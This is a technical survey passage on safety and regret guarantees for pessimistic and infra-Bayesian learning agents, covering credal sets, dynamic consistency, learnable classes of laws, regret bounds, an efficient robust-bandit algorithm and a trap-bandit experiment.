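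In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) measure harm by the posterior's own probabilities. They propose training a predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language, without ever rewarding it for the effects of its answers. Their theorem caps the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor at C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the cap would be one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small but don't calculate them for a real system.

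The paper also requires the class to contain a correct causal model, and justifies this by allowing hypotheses of unlimited length in language, mathematics and code. Such a class is far too large to search exhaustively. The safety theorem doesn't depend on the class containing a correct model, because a predictor counts as dangerous only if the posterior assigns too high a risk to using it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state that the posterior can be wrong under misspecification, and that their theorems don't settle whether it reflects the relevant hazards. For the vial robot, a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would be honest in the paper's sense, but it would put the risk of going fast at about 0.14%, and the robot would still break most of the vials.

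### Requirements and remaining guarantees

| Theorem | What the class must contain | What survives without the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter: the agent probably never causes a new event first | The true environment and its twin for that event | The same protection, if every model has a twin with a fixed share of its weight; no limit on calls to the mentor |
| Ebtekar and Cohen: the reward-maximizing policy never triggers a simple event first | Every environment that a program can approximate from below | The full safety result, for an incomputable agent; no limit on calls to the mentor |
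| Cohen, Hutter and Nanda: the imitator converges to the demonstrator | The demonstrator's policy | Each action is at most as likely as under any plausible policy, but all of those may be wrong |
| Cohen and colleagues: a limit on divergence from the pessimistic imitator also covers the person | The demonstrator's policy | A limit on divergence from the imitator only |
| Bengio, Cohen and colleagues: the true risk is at most the highest plausible estimate | The true theory | A limit on the risk that the closest or plausible theories predict |
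| Bengio, Richardson and colleagues: training rarely produces a dangerous predictor | A correct causal model, for accuracy but not for this theorem | The theorem, with harm measured by a posterior that may be wrong |

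## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

Most safety theorems for pessimistic agents and imitators require the model class to contain the exact truth. This is hard to arrange when every hypothesis must give a probability for everything the agent might observe. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, allows a hypothesis to describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open. They introduced it online, as Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

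Suppose an agent guesses each bit of an endless sequence before seeing it, earning 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Every even-numbered bit is 0, but the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that the agent could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for the odd-numbered bits too, and those probabilities will almost certainly be wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can consist of only the claim that the even-numbered bits are 0. The agent then plans for the worst sequence that fits this claim.

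### Credal sets and lower expectations

Formally, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions over bit sequences that give probability 1 to every even-numbered bit being 0. One member makes each odd-numbered bit a fair coin toss, another makes them all 1, and others give them values that no program can compute. The agent does not assign probabilities to which member is right. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

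A set of this kind is a credal set, which means that it is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) and closed (it contains its limits). The lower expectation of a quantity f under a credal set C is the lowest average that any member gives it:

E_C[f] = min E_P[f], where the minimum runs over every distribution P in C.

Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that requiring the set of probability distributions to be closed and convex doesn't affect decisions. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, the lower expectation of a bet that pays $1 on heads is $0.20, and adding all the probabilities in between doesn't change it.

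In the running example, f is the agent's average reward. An agent that always guesses 0 earns 1 on every even step. In the worst sequence every odd bit is 1, so the lower expectation is 0.5 per step. No other deterministic policy does better, because for each one the set contains a sequence that makes every odd guess wrong. Tossing a coin for each odd guess would raise the lower expectation to 0.75 if the bits could not depend on the tosses. But someone else may be able to read or bias a random number generator, so Diffractor and Vanessa treat the generator as part of the environment and consider only deterministic policies.

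Kosoy illustrates credal sets with a well-known experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet that pays $100 on either color less if the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability explains this, because a Bayesian's values for the two bets on one urn must add up to $100. If the credal set for the second urn contains every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet has a worst-case expected value of $40. The experiment shows that people often treat ignorance this way, but it doesn't show that doing so is wise.

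Replacing the credal set with a Bayesian prior over its members doesn't help, as Kosoy explains in an interview on the podcast AXRP. Averaging the members under the prior gives a single distribution, which again makes definite predictions about the part of the environment that the agent doesn't understand.

### Laws, Murphy and regret

An agent that acts needs hypotheses about how the environment responds. A law Λ gives a credal set Λ(h, a) for the next observation and reward after every history h and action a. An environment satisfies the law if its distribution over the next observation and reward always lies in that set. In the running example, the set for an even step contains only the distribution that gives 0 with probability 1, and the set for an odd step contains every distribution over the two bits. The general theory also allows laws in which the environment responds to the agent's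 whole policy.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans and cooks in a building with people in it. A law could give precise probabilities for how objects move and a wide credal set for what the people do, which might depend on how the robot treated them before.

Let V_ν(π) be the expected average reward of a policy π in an environment ν, with later rewards discounted and the discount weights scaled to add up to 1. The value of the policy under a law is its value in the worst environment that satisfies the law:

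V_Λ(π) = min V_ν(π), where the minimum runs over every environment ν that satisfies Λ.

Researchers call the imaginary opponent who picks this environment Murphy. Murphy knows the agent's policy and can choose a different member of the credal set at each step, so Murphy can give a bad action high rewards for a while to cause a larger loss later. Kosoy notes that the mathematics is the same as for a two-player zero-sum game. But Murphy only represents caution about what the agent can't predict, and the real environment need not be hostile.

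Infra-Bayesian regret compares a policy with the best policy for the same law:

Reg(π, Λ) = max V_Λ(π′) − V_Λ(π), where the maximum runs over every policy π′.

In the running example, the best possible value is 0.5. An agent that always guesses 1 gets every even bit wrong, and Murphy can make every odd bit 0, so the agent's value is 0 and its regret is 0.5. Learnability is defined as it is for ordinary environments, except that this regret, rather than the usual one, must go to zero on every law in the class as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

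An agent that assumes the worst case within each law can still be Bayesian about which law holds. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that gives each law a prior weight and minimizes the weighted average of its regrets. If a countable class of laws is learnable and every law in it has positive weight, this agent learns the class. Finding its exact policy is usually intractable, so researchers prefer theorems that hold for any policy with low regret.

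### A bet against Omega

One argument for using credal sets is a thought experiment about betting. Two yes-or-no questions, A and B, each independently have a 50% chance of the answer yes. An opponent called Omega knows both answers, can predict how the player would bet on each question, and chooses which one to ask. The player can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet pays 1.1 and a wrong one costs 1.

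A Bayesian who thinks that the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, whichever question comes up, expects a gain of 0.05 and bets. But Omega asks a question that the player will get wrong whenever there is one. The player is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so the true expectation is

1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475.

An infra-Bayesian player can use a credal set that fixes the probabilities of the answers but lets Omega's choice of question depend on them in any way. If the player would bet yes on both questions, the worst member of the set has Omega ask a question whose answer is no whenever there is one, which gives −0.475. The other three pairs of bets have the same value. Betting on only one of the questions is worse, at −0.5, because Omega can ask the other question whenever the bet would win. Declining is worth 0 under every member, so the player declines.

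The result depends on details of the setup. If the two answers always agreed, a player who bet yes on both would be right half the time, and Omega could not prevent it. Omega must also be able to predict the bets. A player who chose between yes and no with a private coin toss, after hearing the question, would gain 0.05 on average whatever Omega did, so the infra-Bayesian player would prefer tossing the coin to declining.

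Some presentations call this a Dutch book, a series of bets that looks fair but is certain to lose money. In the usual Dutch book argument, the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor and exploits contradictions in the bettor's probabilities. Here, Omega knows the answers, and the player still wins a quarter of the rounds. The example therefore shows the danger of betting against someone better informed, but it doesn't show that the Bayesian's beliefs are inconsistent.

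A further claim is that a Bayesian must either lose money or believe, oddly, that betting on an answer affects whether it is true. Suppose the Bayesian's joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice doesn't depend on how the Bayesian bets. Once Omega has asked a question, either yes or no has a probability of at least 1/2, so at least one of the bets looks profitable. To decline, the Bayesian needs a hypothesis under which both bets usually lose. If environments can respond only to the history and the latest action, such a hypothesis seems to make the answer change to contradict the bet.

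But the Bayesian could instead believe that Omega's question depends on how the player is inclined to bet. The answers stay fixed, and the causation isn't odd, because the inclination exists before Omega chooses the question. A Bayesian with this belief who chooses a whole policy in advance calculates an expected payoff of −0.475 for every pair of bets and declines. Even the odd hypothesis would work in repeated play, because it predicts the right number of losses. The Bayesian keeps losing only if the class contains neither hypothesis, as in the bet on the light, where no hypothesis let the bet affect the outcome.

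With the credal set, the player doesn't have to work out Omega's method, because the set covers an Omega who selects against the player, one who picks at random and one who always asks question A. But a player who always declines gives up 0.05 per round whenever Omega is harmless. To avoid this, the player's class would need a second law, under which bets win half the time, and the player would have to place some bets to find out whether it holds.

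### Updating without forgetting the other branches

An infra-Bayesian agent can choose a complete policy at the start and never update, but if it makes decisions as it goes, it needs an update rule. The obvious rule, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately, can lead the agent to abandon its best plan.

Diffractor and Vanessa show the problem with two environments, Copy and Reverse Heads. In both, the agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails." The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and assigns them no probabilities. The rewards below are theirs, except that 0.1 replaces one 0 to make the conflict sharper.

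| Coin | Agent says | Reward in Copy | Reward in Reverse Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | "Heads" | 1 | 0.1 |
| Heads | "Tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | "Heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails | "Tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

If the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails," which helps in Copy and does no harm in Reverse Heads. That leaves two plans, matching the coin and always saying "tails." Matching the coin gives an average reward of 1 in Copy and 0.3 in Reverse Heads, so its worst case is 0.3. Always saying "tails" gives 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. Its worst case is 0.5, so it is the better plan.

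Now suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so updating by Bayes' rule doesn't make either more likely. Saying "heads" now earns 1 or 0.1, depending on the environment, and saying "tails" earns 0 or 1. The worst cases are 0.1 and 0, so the agent says "heads" and abandons its plan, although the plan already allowed for the coin landing heads. This is called dynamic inconsistency. It matters for guarantees because the agent's worst case from the start is 0.3, when it could have been 0.5.

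The mistake is to forget what would have happened if the coin had landed tails. Saying "tails" after heads earns nothing in Copy, but the plan could accept this because Copy pays well in the other branch. The remedy is to attach two numbers to each distribution P, a scale λ and an offset b. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, call the result an affine measure, or a-measure. Its value for a reward function f is

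λ E_P[f] + b.

At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. When the agent makes an observation, it conditions P as usual and also changes the two numbers:

- It multiplies λ by the probability that P gave to the observation.
- It adds to b the old λ times the expected reward from the branches that did not occur, counting those branches as zero where the observation did occur.

After heads, λ is 0.5 for both environments. The offset is 0.5 for Copy, where the reward after tails would have been 1, and 0.25 for Reverse Heads, where it would have been 0.5. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 in Copy and 0.3 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. These values match those in the original plan, so the agent still says "tails."

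A final step rescales the numbers so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. The agent subtracts 0.25 from both offsets, then divides everything by 0.5. Reverse Heads becomes an ordinary distribution with no offset, and Copy keeps an offset of 0.5. The worst cases are now 0.1 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails," in the same order as before.

If the set contains only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option, so the rule gives the same decisions as Bayes' rule. With several distributions, the update depends on the reward function and on what the agent would have done in the other branches, neither of which affects a Bayesian's posterior. For example, if the agent had planned to say "heads" after tails, the offsets would have been 0 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse Heads, and saying "heads" now would have been the better choice.

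### Classes of laws that an agent can learn

Some broad classes of laws without traps are learnable, but not every class is. An ordinary environment is a law whose credal sets each have only one member, so a class containing both Heaven and Hell is still unlearnable.

The simplest of these hypotheses are infra-bandits, laws in which the credal set depends only on the current action. An example is a slot machine whose payout probability can change with every play but always lies between 0.4 and 0.9. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states that every class of infra-bandits is learnable and gives the proof for countable classes.

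Let v(a) be the lowest expected reward that the law allows for action a, and let v* be the highest v(a). Murphy can keep any policy's expected reward at or below v* per step by always choosing the worst distribution for the agent's action. The best value under the law is therefore v*, which the agent could get by always taking the action with the highest v(a). The agent doesn't know which action that is, so it usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far. It also keeps retrying every action, less and less often but never stopping.

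Whatever Murphy does, the best action has an expected reward of at least v* each time the agent takes it. By the law of large numbers, that action's average reward eventually stays above v* minus a small margin. The agent keeps choosing a different action only if that action's average is at least as high, so no action the agent takes often can average much below v* in the long run. Exploration takes up a shrinking share of the steps, and early losses matter less as γ approaches 1, so the regret goes to zero.

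Deceiving the agent doesn't help Murphy. Suppose machine X pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and machine Y has averaged 0.5. Murphy could let X pay 0.9 on average for 1,000 plays and 0.4 from then on. The agent would stay with X for about 4,000 more plays, until X's average fell to 0.5, so the agent would still have averaged 0.5 over all 5,000 plays.

This policy doesn't depend on the list of laws, so the size of the list doesn't matter. For other kinds of laws, the policy may have to be designed for a particular finite class, and a general argument then extends the result to countable classes. We number the laws and start with a policy that has low regret on the first ten. As γ approaches 1, we switch to a policy for the first hundred, then the first thousand, each time waiting until γ is high enough for the regret on every law in the longer list to be small. Every law is eventually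 included and stays included, so the regret on it goes to zero.

When there are only a few actions, this theorem adds little to the guarantee for Exp3, an adversarial bandit algorithm. Exp3 does nearly as well as any fixed action, and one fixed action is sure to average at least v*. Laws are more useful when there are too many actions to try. Kosoy's example is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. There are infinitely many settings, and drivers may change their habits abruptly when a light gets slightly longer. A law could specify that residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but leave open how they divide them between the beach and the cinema.

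Laws can also cover actions with lasting effects. Kosoy proved that any class of communicating finite-state laws is learnable. A finite-state law has a finite number of hidden states, and Murphy picks the distribution of the next state from a credal set that depends on the current state and the agent's action. The law is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does within the law.

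This condition is strict when read literally. If the states in the running example recorded the current bit, Murphy could choose never to produce a 1, and the law would not be communicating. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* still includes similar laws in the class, which makes sense if the state records only the position in the pattern and Murphy chooses the free bits separately.

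The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows what hidden states add. Under one such law, the opponent cooperates with probability at least 0.9 whenever the agent cooperated in the previous round, and may do anything otherwise. With the earlier payoffs, always cooperating earns at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 per round in the long run. An agent with low regret on this law therefore earns about 0.54 or more per round against any opponent who obeys it, including tit-for-tat. An agent that met Exp3's round-by-round bound could earn at most about 0.207 against tit-for-tat.

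### A weaker form of realizability

Infra-Bayesianism replaces realizability with the assumption that the true environment μ satisfies at least one law Λ in the agent's class. Since μ is then one of the environments from which Murphy can choose, any policy π does at least as well in μ as it does in the worst case:

V_μ(π) ≥ V_Λ(π) = V*_Λ − Reg(π, Λ),

where V*_Λ is the best value that any policy has under Λ. If the agent learns the class, its regret goes to zero and it earns at least V*_Λ in the limit. Appel and Kosoy observe that μ may satisfy several laws at once, in which case the agent gets at least the highest of their values.

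They describe this assumption as much weaker and more realistic than ordinary realizability. How much weaker it is depends on the laws. If each law allows only one environment, the assumption is ordinary realizability, and V*_Λ is the highest reward that any policy could earn in μ. A designer can always make the assumption true by including a law that allows every environment, but that law guarantees only the lowest possible reward. A useful law must be true of the environment and still rule out enough other environments to guarantee a good reward.

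A law still has to be exactly true. If one even bit in a thousand is a 1, the law that all even bits are 0 is false and guarantees nothing. But the designer can choose a law that allows for small errors, even ones that never stop. A law that lets each even bit be 1 with a probability of up to 0.01 would be true if the stray 1s were random, and its best value is 0.495 instead of 0.5. Similarly, a fair coin is outside a class whose only hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.51, but it satisfies a law that allows any probability from 0.49 to 0.51.

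Loose laws also make realizability much easier to satisfy with a tractable class. In the running example, the odd bits could come from a process far larger than the agent, or from an opponent who simulates the agent and contradicts every guess about them. The law would still be true, and its guarantee would still hold because it is calculated as if all those guesses were wrong. But if the opponent could also contradict guesses about the even bits, only laws with much weaker guarantees would be true.

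The guarantee covers the agent's total reward, not how the agent earns it. Suppose an agent guesses 1 on even steps until its first wrong odd guess, and 0 on even steps after that. Murphy can't push this agent's average below 0.5 in the long run, so its regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Yet if its odd guesses were right forever, it would get every even bit wrong and average only the guaranteed 0.5, when it could have earned 1 at every step.

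Planning for the worst member of a set of models is older than infra-Bayesianism. In a Markov decision process, the agent observes the state, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. In a robust Markov decision process, each pair of state and action has a set of possible distributions over the next state, and the agent plans for the worst of them. Aryal and colleagues cite 2005 work on these models by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

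According to Appel and Kosoy, most research on learning in robust Markov decision processes assumes that each set is a ball around a central estimate and that the agent trains on the central model. The typical case is a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a real building. The simulator must be accurate, and the agent's class must contain an exact description of it. An infra-Bayesian agent instead starts with many candidate laws and must learn from the real environment, where its data can come from any member of the true law's credal sets. Its laws can also involve states it never observes.

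In both approaches, a small model with wide credal sets can replace a much larger one. The post on *crisp supra decision processes* gives the example of a population of Sumatran tigers that is either extinct or surviving in some area. Suppose a two-state model allows a protected population any yearly survival probability from 0.95 to 0.99. The population then has at least a 59% chance of surviving for ten years. The same guarantee holds in a full model that tracks every animal, as long as the yearly survival probability stays within that range whatever has happened before.

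## What infra-Bayesian guarantees have delivered

The guarantee for a learnable class of laws holds in the limit, as the agent becomes increasingly patient. It doesn't establish how long learning takes or whether a real machine could do the calculations. Since 2024, Kosoy and coauthors have proved bounds on learning speed for several classes of laws and found an efficient algorithm for one narrow class. A small implementation appeared in 2026. The theorems all concern reward, and how they bear on safety is much less clear.

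### Regret bounds for linear laws

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy studies infra-bandits with too many actions to try one by one. After each action, the agent sees an outcome, which may contain more information than the reward. The regret after N rounds is N times the best reward per round that the law guarantees, minus the agent's expected total reward in the worst case.

Treating every action separately gives no useful guarantee here. With a billion actions, Exp3's bound for a million rounds is about 200 million, far more than the agent could possibly lose. Kosoy therefore assumes a linear structure. Each hypothesis is a list of unknown numbers that determine linear equations, and the average outcome of each action must satisfy these equations.

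In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts the doses of several drugs every month for a patient with three possible symptoms, A, B and C. The probability of A depends on the doses and on one unknown number for that patient. The probability of C depends on the doses, on which other symptoms are present and on four more unknown numbers. Nobody understands what causes B, so the law does not constrain it.

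The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and repeats that hypothesis's best action until the average outcome can rule out a large part of the set. If the hypothesis was too optimistic, the outcomes will tend to expose the error. If they don't, the agent is earning about as much as the hypothesis guaranteed. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

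(R/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N + D_Z² × C.

The parameters are:

- D_Z is the number of dimensions of the space of hypotheses.
- D_W is the number of independent equations that each hypothesis imposes.
- C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward.
- R measures how much an error in the estimated numbers can grow when the agent moves from one action to another.
- S, which is at most 1, measures the angle at which the equations meet the edge of the set of possible outcomes.

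Learning is hard when S is small because a tiny error then has a large effect. Suppose the possible outcomes form a disk of radius 1 and the law confines the average outcome to a line that passes 0.99 from the center. The part of the line inside the disk is about 0.28 long. If the line moves outward by 0.01, only one point is left.

The average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of rounds, so reducing it by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many rounds. Learning is much faster if there is a gap, meaning that any wrong hypothesis that would lead the agent to a bad action makes predictions for that action that differ from those of the true law by at least some fixed amount. Total regret then grows only with the logarithm of N.

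Kosoy also proves lower bounds on the regret of any algorithm. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case, and a known result for them implies that regret must grow at least in proportion to D_Z√N. Two new constructions show that any bound of this form must also depend on S and R. Kosoy doesn't know whether the factor involving D_W is necessary.

The bound covers a law that fixes the probability of symptom A at some unknown value, but not one that only requires it to be between 0.2 and 0.3. This restriction to equations matters a great deal for misspecification, because intervals are the natural way for a law to allow for small errors. For example, a law might let each even bit be 1 with a probability of up to 0.01.

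The construction for S shows how hard inequalities can be to learn. As S approaches zero, each hypothesis in the construction reduces to a single inequality on the average outcome. If the actions are directions in a space of D dimensions, the regret over N rounds grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). For D = 101, with rewards between −1 and 1, the average regret after a million rounds is at least about 0.15 per round. An agent with only a few actions doesn't have this problem, because it can try each of them often.

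### A prediction market with laws as bettors

Appel and Kosoy allow any convex credal set. Their method separates learning from acting, and the learning part nearly recovers the bound on total error that a Bayesian mixture gets from dominance.

For a finite class, the learner runs an imaginary prediction market. Each law has a bettor with a share of the total wealth. In every round, the market produces a forecast, a single probability distribution over the next observation. A law's bettor bets against the forecast if the forecast lies outside that law's credal set. The algorithm chooses the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens.

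If the environment satisfies a law and the forecasts keep falling far outside its credal sets, that law's bettor makes a steady profit. This can't continue, since no bettor can own more than all the wealth. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total error of the forecasts relative to any true law is therefore at most

ln( 2|H| / δ ),

where |H| is the number of laws. The error in each round is the expected squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1, from the forecast to the nearest member of the law's credal set. For 2^100 laws and 99% confidence, the limit is about 75. The corresponding limit for a Bayesian mixture was about 69, but that one required an exactly true hypothesis, whereas here a true law is enough.

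Forecasts that agree with a true law can still be too optimistic. Suppose the law only guarantees that an action's average reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8. A market that always forecasts 0.9 is consistent with the law but overestimates the reward in every round. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the forecasts overestimate rewards. This limits the total overestimate over T rounds to roughly a constant times √T.

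The agent must balance earning reward against finding out which laws hold. The decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses, measures how well it can do both. Appel and Kosoy's version gives the regret per round that the agent may have to accept from laws whose credal sets lie within an average distance ε of the forecast. If the forecasts are good enough, total regret grows roughly as √T when the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, and roughly as T^(3/4) when it shrinks as √ε. In the second case, the lower bound is only about √T, so the theory doesn't give the exact rate. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep its regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

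For Kosoy's linear laws with finitely many outcomes, the new method replaces D_Z² with D_Z in the regret bound. If the hypotheses have ten dimensions, the agent needs about a hundredth as many rounds as before to reach a given average regret.

A second application is to episodic robust Markov decision processes. With n states, k actions and H steps per episode, the regret after T episodes is at most about H√(n³kT), again leaving out constants and logarithms. The credal sets can have any convex shape here, so inequalities are allowed. Suppose there are 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, and an episode's total expected reward is at most 1. Bringing the average regret down to 0.01 would take about 5 billion episodes, compared with about 50 billion under the best earlier bound.

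The best policy in hindsight is a tougher benchmark than the law's guarantee, but Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust Markov decision processes in which regret against it grows exponentially with episode length.

### Which of these agents a computer could run

Kosoy's thesis did not account for computing time. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for the episodic setting is not efficient, and they left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret proportional to √T in that setting.

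*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm for a class of linear laws. Its running time is polynomial in the number of rounds T and the length of the problem's description, and its regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. The class is narrow because the set of actions and the set of outcomes must each be a ball, and the reward must be a linear function of both. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so most computer scientists would expect them to have no efficient algorithm.

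A simpler algorithm, whose regret grows as T^(2/3), illustrates the approach. The agent maintains an ellipsoid, initially small, that contains the combinations of actions and average outcomes it has found to be possible. It works in blocks and repeats one action throughout each block. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some action, the agent tries that action. Otherwise, it chooses the action whose worst outcome in the ellipsoid is best.

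At the end of the block, the agent averages the outcomes and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average falls outside it. For a million rounds, each block would have 10,000 rounds, so the noise in each average is on the order of 0.01. Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by a constant factor, so only a small number can occur.

The agent may never learn the whole law with this method. If Murphy always avoids some of the outcomes that the law allows, the agent never learns that they are possible. This doesn't lower the agent's reward, because outcomes that never occur can't affect it.

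The result shows that an agent can learn some partial hypotheses efficiently without modeling the rest of the environment. But it doesn't even cover the doctor's problem, where the doses fill a cube and the probabilities of the eight combinations of symptoms don't fill a ball. It still assumes the environment satisfies one of the laws exactly.

### A bandit with a trap

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state. The program stores each set of a-measures as a list of its corner points, and the list doesn't grow because the update rule never creates new corners.

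In one test, the first of two slot machines pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees a payout probability of at least 0.4, even if the first keeps paying more often. It has nothing to learn, because its class contains only one law. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one particular pair of probabilities. Some of these agents choose the first machine. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second.

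The main experiment does involve learning, because the agent doesn't know which of two machines gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which does so with probability 0.3. The world can also be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better machine has a small chance of producing a reward of −1,000 on each play. The reported regrets are for a 1% chance and runs of 100 plays.

The Bayesian agents in this table assign a prior probability to the risky worlds and always choose the action with the highest expected reward. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and plans for whichever kind of world is worse. Regret is the ordinary kind, measured relative to an agent that knows the true world.

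| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The Bayesian with the wrong prior expects about 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × (0.7 − 10) = 0.6 from the better machine and 0.3 from the other, so it keeps playing the better machine until the first catastrophe proves that the world is risky. Thompson sampling barely helps, with a catastrophe rate of 0.645.

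The infra-Bayesian agent instead works out which machine pays less and stays with it, since the better one might be the trap. In a safe world, it earns 0.4 less than it could on nearly every play. It never discovers that the world is safe, because it would have to play the better machine to find out. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of plays. This doesn't contradict the regret bounds, which only limit how far an agent falls short of what its law guarantees.

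Aryal and colleagues call the 1% prior misspecified, but it still gives positive weight to the true environment. Realizability holds in every row of the table, and the Bayesian agent learns the truth after a serious mistake. The experiment therefore tests sensitivity to a bad prior and bears only indirectly on what happens when the true environment is outside the model class.

The bad prior was also extreme. Under these payoffs, a Bayesian who has identified the better machine still avoids it if the probability of a risky world is above about 4%, so an even prior would have made the Bayesian much as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. A direct test of realizability would leave the risky worlds out of both agents' hypotheses. Neither agent would then have reason to avoid the trap, unless the infra-Bayesian agent had a law loose enough to allow for the trap.

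### When the world is kinder than the law

David Matolcsi concludes in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* that laws help prevent the failures that ordinary hypotheses allow, but only if the laws account for most of the good things that happen to the agent.

The square-free sequence is 1 at square-free positions and 0 elsewhere. An ordinary agent could have low regret on every finite-state hypothesis and still choose a bad action whenever its observations follow this sequence. Suppose the agent loses 10 for each observation of 1, loses 1 each time it plays action Y, and loses nothing for playing action X. Suppose also that it has the flawed policy of playing Y as long as the observations follow the sequence.

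We can now add a law under which every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 and the others are free. If Murphy makes all the free bits 1, two thirds of the sequence is 1s and the agent loses about 6.67 per step. If Murphy instead produces the square-free sequence, about 60.8% of the bits are 1, and the agent loses 6.08 per step from the observations and 1 from playing Y, for a total of 7.08. The flawed policy's worst case is therefore at least 0.41 per step worse than the best policy's, so an agent that learns this law can't have the flaw.

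A slightly weaker law doesn't have this effect. If the law covers only every fourth bit, Murphy can make the agent lose 7.5 per step with 1s alone and has no reason to produce the square-free sequence. The flawed policy then has no regret. The law also needs more detail if the loss from the mistake is smaller relative to the other losses. If each 1 caused a loss of 100 instead of 10, the law would have to cover the multiples of the squares of the first seven primes. In general, a low-regret agent can make any mistake that adds less loss than the difference between the worst case the law allows and the loss in the actual environment.

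Matolcsi makes the same point with a hot stove. Suppose an agent has learned a law under which touching the stove always causes a loss of 1, while everything else in the world may cause a loss of up to 10 a day. On a day when everything else causes a loss of only 5, the agent could touch the stove and lose 6 in total, which is within the guaranteed limit of 10. A policy of touching the stove on such days has no regret under this law, because Murphy would have to give up 5 to make the agent lose 1.

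In the comments on the post, Kosoy replied that an agent touches the stove to explore, which any agent must do to learn, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that the agent in the example had already learned that the stove burns, and that a change in the weather shouldn't remove the guarantee.

Kosoy then agreed that a regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but replied that the natural algorithms with such bounds follow the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so they would touch it only if a plausible hypothesis favored doing so. This is a reasonable answer about particular algorithms, though accepting it means giving up the aim of proving good behavior from low regret alone.

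Kosoy looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude the behavior. One proposal was to require the agent to converge to a policy that remains optimal when the true law includes a little noise. With noise, good days sometimes happen by accident, so touching the stove on those days would reduce the agent's reward. Kosoy soon withdrew the proposal because an environment can satisfy two laws at once, one more detailed than the other, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both.

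Kosoy's example has two observations, p and q, and two actions, a and b. Seeing q adds a loss of 1, and taking b adds a loss of 0.1. If the agent knows nothing about how the observations arise, it can take b after every p without regret, because in the worst case p never appears. That policy could be right under a more detailed law in which b makes p more likely, even though it seems to waste 0.1.

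Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch the stove. The agent can never fully establish that the stove always burns, because there might always be some way in which touching it helps.

The false promises in Morse code also remain a problem. Matolcsi shows that an agent with the optimal policy for its prior over laws can still keep obeying the messages. A long message contains many harmless 0s, which Murphy would not send if free to choose the observations. The agent therefore concludes that some law forces Murphy to send the message and then keep the promise. This failure requires a contrived prior, as in the ordinary case.

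### Finding the right laws

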